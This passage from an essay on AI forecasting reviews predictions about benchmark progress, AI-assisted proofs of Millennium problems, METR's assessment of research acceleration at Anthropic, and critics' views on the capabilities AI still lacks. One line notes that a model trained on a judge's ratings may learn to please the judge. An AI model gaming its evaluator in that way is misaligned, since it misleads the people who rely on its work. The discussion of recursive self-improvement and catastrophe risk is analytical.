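Todd cites a later update from the project, which found that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, and he calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. That seems generous on time horizons. In a central version of the scenario's model, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026, while Todd expects about six hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the shortfall is roughly 16 months of progress.

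In fairness, the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast. If someone thinks AI will probably come soon but might take many decades, their most likely date is earlier than their median. Such a forecaster would expect events to run behind the scenario more often than ahead of it.

### The panel fell behind within months

The expert panel started later than the AI Digest survey and had more recent results to work from, but its forecasts proved less accurate. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro was also well above those of the experts, the superforecasters and the public, and models passed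 it a year early.

Most panel members expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. They expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

Forecasters seem to have been about right for 2025 and then too slow for 2026, partly because the forecasts came from different groups. The AI Digest's respondents, who were AI enthusiasts, correctly expected 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025. Most of the panel, a much broader group asked eight months later, expected less than 40% at the end of 2026. Cotra made forecasts for both years, so her record gives a cleaner comparison.

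### Cotra's forecast and her correction

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5.

That model came out in November 2025, 13 months before her deadline. With a doubling time of *d* months, the horizon at the deadline would be 4.8 × 2^(13/*d*) hours. The answer depends heavily on which of METR's estimates of *d* one uses:

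| Doubling time | Models used to estimate it | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Since 2019 | About 17 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | About 39 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | About 105 hours |

Cotra started from the long-run trend, which gave her a little under 20 hours, and added a few hours in case the recent speed-up was real.

In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. With ten months of the year left, Cotra published a correction on Planned Obsolescence (2026), saying she now thought agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours by December on the kind of task METR used, if anyone could measure it.

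She didn't rely much on the 12-hour estimate, because its 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. She was more persuaded by METR's 19 tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She also argued that very long tasks may differ less from shorter ones than they seem to, because several people can divide up a month-long project even though they can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage others and complete projects of almost any size. She doubted that this would work fully, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

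The correction may have gone too far. METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, close to her January forecast and only about a quarter of her revised one. But METR used new, harder tasks for that figure, and the newest models might have scored much higher on the old ones, so her revised forecast can't be scored properly.

Her other forecasts for 2026 more clearly underestimated progress. She expected a score of about 80% on FrontierMath by December, but models had reached 94% by September. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December, but the first two alone had $100 billion by July. She also thought AI probably wouldn't be able to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Her forecasts were too high on most tests for 2025 and too low on FrontierMath for 2026,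 so the shift from overestimating to underestimating can't be due only to different people making the forecasts.

### Old trends and straight lines

Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. A halfway forecast may be a poor guess under either trend. For example, somebody who couldn't choose between 17 hours and 105 might answer 42, which would be wrong by a factor of about 2.5 whichever trend held. A wide range would have described the uncertainty better.

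His other mistake was to read test scores as if each percentage point were equally hard to gain. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled the number of problems it can solve. Log-odds show this more clearly. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, they are

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the log-odds of a model's score rise in a straight line with its capability. Equal steps in log-odds on a test therefore mean equal gains in capability:

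| Change in score | Percentage points | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |

A rise from 2% to 4% is thus about as large as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%.

Forecasts for FrontierMath differ greatly depending on whether they extend past gains in percentage points or in log-odds. The best score rose from 2% to 40.7% during the year to December 2025, a gain of about 39 points, or 3.5 in log-odds. A forecaster who assumed the same rate of gain in points would have expected 70% by September 2026, while one who assumed the same rate in log-odds would have expected 91%, close to the actual 94%.

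This example makes the method look a little better than it is, because it starts just before o3. If the year had started a few weeks later, at 24%, extending the log-odds would have given only 55% for September. Log-odds don't help choose the starting point. They can also lead to overconfidence near the top of a test. Some of the AI Digest's forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise quickly to about 90%, because scores usually climb fast once they pass the middle, but they reached only 81%.

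### Two Millennium problems in under three months

The largest misses were in mathematics. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, in the fourth round of a survey that Grace began in 2016. One question was when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The median answer was about 2054, nearly 30 years away, but AI solved such a problem 21 months after the survey.

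Other groups expected it sooner, but still later than it happened. The expert panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave about 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. That question also requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

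The first to fall was the Navier–Stokes problem. The equation describes how a fluid moves:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure (for a fluid of density 1), ν is its viscosity, or resistance to flow, and **f** is any outside force. Viscosity tends to smooth out the motion. The question was whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

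OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives a proof that a smooth force can drive a fluid to infinite speed. The fluid starts at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. Infinite speed would be trivial to produce with an infinitely strong force, so the difficulty was to find a flow in which the terms of the equation become enormous but cancel so closely that the remaining force, **f**, stays smooth.

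OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that the flow stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids with no viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the project began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People chose the problem and steered the search, but the agents found the argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the public can't use the model the agents run on.

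Even after this, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

The hypothesis, from 1859, is about a function that begins as the sum

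ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and that mathematicians extend to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Apart from some easily found cases, every *s* that makes the function zero should have a real part of exactly ½. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. The volunteers and organisations who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, in a joint statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). They confirmed that the library stated the hypothesis correctly, and that the code ran without errors and proved exactly that statement. Several independent checking programs then accepted every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann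 Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish.

Some warning had come on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested in October that people and AI might prove the full hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026).

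Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. One reason the gap was small for the quasi-Riemann proof may be that, on Keating's reading, it used many ideas that people had already toyed with but never managed to put together. The forecasters may also have misjudged how hard the problem was, not just what the machines could do. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, and if it is correct, the problem was within human reach too.

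### Dates that passed without the event

Musk has been wrong in the other direction for a decade. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he said more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. At the end of 2024, driverless cars from all companies provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Musk also said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years.

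Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, which is a much narrower claim. He has also predicted that AI will be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% between 2026 and 2030. Neither has happened yet, but the periods he gave haven't ended.

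Todd suggests treating a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. This range fits Amodei's prediction about code fairly well, but it would have been useless for Musk's predictions about cars. The rule probably works best where people can easily correct mistakes, as they can with chatbots but not with household robots.

### Whether the questions favour fast progress

Forecasting contests may exaggerate how much people underestimate AI, because they need questions that somebody can score later. Problems whose answers a program can check suit reinforcement learning best, and they are also the easiest to turn into forecasting questions. A Lean proof is an extreme example, since a computer can check all of it. As in the 2022 tournament, several forecasts that are too low may also reflect a single mistake.

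The annual *State of AI Report* includes predictions about products, laws and companies as well as research. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the results for 69 predictions since 2018, of which 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. Of the ten for the year to autumn 2026, only two came fully true. One of the failed predictions was that a large retailer would make over 5% of its online sales through AI agents.

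This doesn't show that its authors expect too much of AI in general. They choose striking events and allow a year for each, so most of their failed predictions are bound to look too optimistic. They have also been too pessimistic at times. They predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fall, but it roughly doubled to $3 billion.

Employment and economic output are a better test, because they matter whether or not they are easy to predict. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on either by now, and there has been no large effect so far. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate sceptics predict. Epoch AI's analysis largely supports this view, except on revenue.

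AI revenue is hard to dismiss as evidence because nobody can train a model on it directly. Forecasters underestimated it in both years, which shows that customers want AI much more than expected. However, a company may spend heavily on AI tools before it gets more work done.

Planning a wedding is at the other extreme. In January Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would still be unable to organise one for 100 guests, including finding the venue, negotiating with caterers and planning the seating. Ten months later, Understanding AI gave wedding planning as an example of a task that might still be hard for a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody regularly publishes scores for such work, so overly optimistic forecasts about it would rarely be noticed.

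## Late 2026: How near general capability is, and what may still be missing

AI research matters more for forecasts than any other job AI might learn, because faster research would make every later advance come sooner. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. I. J. Good expected something like it by 1978. Until the autumn of 2026, hardly anyone outside the leading companies had seen the internal data that might show whether it had begun.

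### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's training methods had become, and figures for training compute and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 staff, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

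METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

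This means that Anthropic gained about as many points in one year as it used to gain in two, not that the models are twice as good. By Naam's rule of thumb, five more points double the 80% time horizon, so gaining points twice as fast would halve the horizon's doubling time.

The estimate relies on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Without them, as thezvi notes, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Over one year, a single jump can look the same as a sustained increase in pace. Anthropic's own last estimate, made before the newest models, was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

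METR points out that the earlier rate may also have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look fast. The pace has also changed before. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, and that the arrival of reasoning models best explained this. Scores jumped and then rose two to three times as fast as before. That change came mostly from people finding a better way to train models, so a doubling alone doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development.

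METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent change. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If we split the 1.9-fold acceleration in that proportion on a logarithmic scale, AI alone made progress about 1.67 times as fast (1.9^0.8). Tadepalli attributes less than half to AI, which would put the figure below 1.38. He points out that a company has more reason to buy chips for experiments when AI makes its researchers more productive.

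Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) also cites an experiment in which people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. In the model that Tadepalli uses, 12 times as much labour with the same computing power would make progress 3.9 times as fast. Making progress 1.9 times as fast would need only about 3.2 times as much labour.

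Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Mother Jones reports that one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on their permission to do such studies.

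A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but suggests they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Google and OpenAI saw less

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the figures behind this finding. Google's internal index, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

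However, 0.118 is 1.3 times 0.091, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times at Anthropic. A few months of data isn't enough to distinguish a 30% speed-up from none. Google also relied on a survey of 12 senior staff, whose impressions may be no more reliable than those of Anthropic's researchers.

AI writes over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but staff left only 11.9% of code changes entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still choose research directions, design experiments and work out why training runs go wrong. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's earlier trend, but Google attributes this to extra investment and computing power.

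In the same month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader who co-wrote the first Atari paper in 2013, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. These remarks and the October report can both be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a lab may need AI's help just to keep up its old pace. But neither Brin nor Kavukcuoglu gave a number, and both have a commercial interest in making such claims.

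According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published richer data than METR could, and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. So of the three companies, only Anthropic has evidence of a large speed-up. It may use AI better than its rivals. It may also have been catching up with them, using a great deal of new money, in which case its scores would have risen faster even without AI's help.

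### From faster research to everything else

People who expect general capability soon usually argue that AI will take over more and more of the work of AI research, because the research produces better AI, which can do more of the work. They expect AI systems to become better than people at all of AI research before long. The systems would then work out whatever is still missing for other jobs, such as better memory or more skilful robot hands.

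Because of the last step, a missing ability doesn't by itself show that general capability is far off. A method that would take people ten years to find might take one year if research went ten times as fast. But research would have to speed up in having new ideas too, and METR measured the speed-up only on well-specified tasks.

The second step can fail too. Suppose each new generation of AI makes research *s* times as fast, while the next improvement of the same size takes *w* times as much work. Each generation then takes *w*/*s* times as long as the one before. With *s* at 1.5 and *w* at 1.2, the ratio is 0.8, so if the first generation takes 12 months, the next takes 9.6 and the one after that 7.7. On paper, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. If we swap the two numbers, the generations take 12, 15 and then 19 months, and progress slows even though AI is helping more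 each time.

Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A weaker loop still helps. If every unit of progress from people, chips and money brings a further fraction *r* through AI's help, and that brings *r*² more, and so on, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

A loop sustains itself only if *r* reaches 1, so Naam's estimate corresponds roughly to an *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make progress 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast. The 1.67-fold gain implied by METR's figures would require an *r* of 0.4. On this simplified account, the loop is stronger under METR's figures than under Naam's estimate, but it would still fade without more people, chips and money.

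How fast *r* is rising matters most, and nobody has published a good estimate of it. At Anthropic, AI still works mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that it would soon do more by itself. METR found no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would hold back progress in the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about this several times during the project and aren't confident. Naam writes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

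### The dates, and what they are for

| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind interviewed for Gladstone AI, October 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement begins | Within 3 to 12 months |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An "intelligence explosion" | 2027 |
| Benjamin Todd, from Anthropic's data, November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027 |
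| | That research is nearly all automated | Plausibly the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI's goal | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2026 | A system with all the cognitive abilities people have | 50% by the end of 2030 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | A system that passes its harder test, which includes assembling a model car | Median of November 2030 |
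| Dwarkesh Patel, June 2025 | AI that learns any office job as easily as a person does | 50% by 2032 |

The Gladstone AI interviews come from *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, Kokotajlo's date from Mother Jones, Todd's from thezvi and OpenAI's goal from The Indian Express. All the dates before 2030 are for automated AI research, and they apply to general capability only if the rest of the argument holds. Todd's dates also extend a trend in one company's data, which is riskier with a new trend than an old one.

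Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, moved his expected dates later during 2025 and has now moved them earlier again. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has moved much further. In 2020 her median for transformative AI was about 2052. In November 2026 she said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, meaning that this is the result if one simply extends the trend. She also called for far more evidence than companies have released.

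Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, warned of a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. He was talking about harm and gave no probability, though people have taken the warning as a forecast for AGI. In 2023 he estimated when AI could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, which is a far higher standard than matching skilled people. He gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

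Hassabis's forecast has been the steadiest. He has said that DeepMind's founders expected in 2010 that AGI would take about 20 years, so his date has hardly changed. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety*, he thinks AGI still needs one or two breakthroughs as large as AlphaGo. Many sceptics also think something is missing, and he disagrees with them mainly about how long it will take to find.

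### Work that nobody can mark

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities.

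The evidence for a chasm is good. Companies can run reinforcement learning millions of times on a proof or a program, but not on a decision about whom to hire. METR's finding at Anthropic concerns the kind of work where progress is fastest. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, none of the designs were useful.

A wide gap between checkable tasks and tasks that are hard to score could still close. Models may be improving at both but faster at the checkable ones, and METR found progress on tasks that are hard to score. Developers can also train models on the judgements of people or other models, as OpenAI did before ChatGPT and DeepMind did with SIMA 2. This works less well than an exact check, because the model may learn to please the judge.

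The economist Robin Hanson asks in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias) whether an AI system that becomes superb at mathematics and code will then learn everything else easily. Good mathematics students tend to learn other hard subjects well. Hanson bets that this is because they have better brains, not because mathematics taught them a few general tricks that a machine could also pick up from it. If so, developers will have to extend AI to the rest of the economy one field at a time.

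He supports this with two economic observations, and neither is very strong. He writes that AI companies' revenue has levelled off far below what their spending requires. The shortfall is real, but the leading companies' revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and July 2026. He also notes that programmers' total pay hasn't noticeably risen, though it should have if AI made each of them much more productive. But that total could stay level or fall if AI does the work instead of helping with it.

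Hanson's earlier forecasts were too slow. In 2012 he asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years, and the typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way to human level. He concluded that the rest might take two to four centuries. Narayanan and Kapoor have done better so far. They predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects would take decades, and no large effect on jobs or output has appeared. But less than two years have passed, and someone who expected a huge effect in 2030 would also have predicted little by now.

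Models are uneven even on very simple tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%.

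That fall is about what one would expect from a system that is right 97% of the time and has to be right five times in a row (0.97⁵ = 0.86). The questions therefore reveal occasional failures that a person wouldn't expect, rather than a large area where models are helpless. Such failures matter most when nobody checks the work. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text.

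### Learning on the job

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release, is what critics most often say AI lacks. A language model's connections stay fixed once training ends, so it starts every job as it started the last one, whereas a new employee is usually much more useful after six months than in the first week. In June 2025 Patel argued that without continual learning, AI couldn't replace most office workers even if it no longer fell short in other respects.

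Companies have good reasons not to let a released model keep training. A network stores everything it has learned in the same connections, so training it on one firm's invoices can make it worse at chemistry. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A developer can reduce it by mixing old training data with the new, much as DQN replayed old frames, but doing this separately for millions of customers would be expensive. A model that changes every day would also differ from the version the company tested for safety.

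The usual substitute is to let the model write notes and read them later. Better record-keeping was enough to bring GPT-6 Astra close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but those games are short. Over months of work, the notes grow longer than the model can use well at once, and it has to predict which information it will need. Notes also can't record a skill that nobody can put into words.

How much the lack of continual learning matters depends on the job and on how general capability is defined. An accountant's knowledge of a client is mostly in documents already, so notes may be a good substitute. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a scale on which long-term memory is one of ten equal parts, so a system that could store no new memories would score at most 90%. Patel predicted that AI would have an even chance by 2028 of doing a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing up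 the receipts. This is a useful test, because if a model with a folder of notes can do that, the lack of continual learning will have been less of a barrier than he thought.

Richard Sutton makes a deeper version of the objection. He developed much of the theory of reinforcement learning, including the update rule that TD-Gammon used. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that methods that make use of more computing power always end up beating methods built on human knowledge. Sutton doesn't read this as a prediction of language models, though many people do. In September 2025 he told Patel that these models imitate what people write, have no goal of their own in the world, and don't learn from what happens next. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

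Richard Sutton's forecasting record is respectable. In 2015 he gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and 50% by 2040, a bolder forecast than most of his colleagues made. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver predicted that experience would become the main source of improvement, and developers have since moved heavily towards reinforcement learning.

But text has proved a better starting point than Sutton thought. DeepSeek's model could learn from its own attempts at hard problems only because training on text had already taught it to solve some of them. Part of his objection still stands, because this learning from experience happens before release, inside the company, on problems people have prepared.

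### Predicting the world instead of the next word

Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, thinks language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a person foresee what an action will do. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that would learn one mainly from video. It would predict a summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, because predicting details such as how each leaf on a tree will move is impossible and unnecessary.

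LeCun has made specific predictions based on his view, and two of them were wrong. In January 2022 he said that no model trained only on text would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, because nobody writes that down. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering that the object moves. People may not have written down that exact fact, but they had written enough about tables for the models to learn it.

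He also argued that a long answer was bound to go wrong, because errors compound with each token, as they do with each step of a robot's chore. With one fatal mistake per 1,000 tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 tries. The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models notice mistakes and go back to fix them, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines.

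His positive proposal has done better than these criticisms. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which LeCun helped to develop, was trained on over a million hours of video and then on just 62 hours of robot recordings. It could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories where it had not been trained, with success rates of 65% to 80%. DeepMind's MuZero and the Dreamer agents had already shown that an agent can need much less practice if it learns a model of the world. LeCun may well be right about the best way to build robots but wrong about how much desk work models trained mainly on text can do.

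### A skill, or the ability to acquire one

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form, averaged over many tasks,

intelligence = how far the task differs from past experience / (built-in knowledge + practice)

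By this measure, playing a game well is little evidence of intelligence if the model has read every guide to it. AlphaZero's skill at chess is also little evidence, because it took millions of games to learn. An AI could therefore do every job in an office without counting as very intelligent, if its makers had trained it for each one.

Chollet's record is mixed. He said for years that making language models larger wouldn't solve his first set of puzzles, and in 2024 GPT-4o still scored only about 5%. That December, o3 scored 76%, after OpenAI had added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. He called it a real breakthrough, and in 2025 he shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five. He was right that something was missing, but developers found it within months of his most public statements of that view. Developers have now filled such gaps often enough that a missing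 ability should count for less than it used to as a reason to expect a long wait.

The distinction still matters for forecasts, even if it doesn't matter to an employer who needs the accounts done. If models acquire skills efficiently, they should cope with new work soon after it appears. If they depend on preparation, companies will have to gather data or build practice problems for each field. General capability will then arrive as a long series of separate products, and models will take years longer to learn the last remaining jobs.

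### Whether it needs hands

The definitions that cover only cognitive work don't require a machine to handle physical objects. AI research needs very little physical skill, because most experiments are programs running on chips that already exist. Recursive self-improvement could therefore progress far even if robots still struggled with everyday objects such as ziplock bags. Once it required new chip factories and power stations, robots or people would have to build them.

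In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they think annual economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4% to 5%, which would be enormous for a rich country. One reason, from the economist Charles Jones and cited in Faster, Please!, is that when work consists of many parts that all depend on each other, the slowest part limits the whole.

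Suppose, for illustration, that AI could do 40% of all work at no cost, and that everyone who used to do it moved into the other 60%. If the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, output can rise to at most 1/0.6, or 1.67 times its old level. Spread over 15 years, that adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to normal growth. By the same calculation, the gain is much larger once robots can do most of the remaining work. Physical skill may therefore have little effect on when general capability arrives, but a large effect on economic growth afterwards.

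The example assumes that demand stays the same, but people would probably buy more of whatever AI made cheap, and new products would appear. It also leaves out the harm AI could do. Software that can break into a power company's network doesn't need a physical body to do it, and a system that could design a weapon might pay people to build it.
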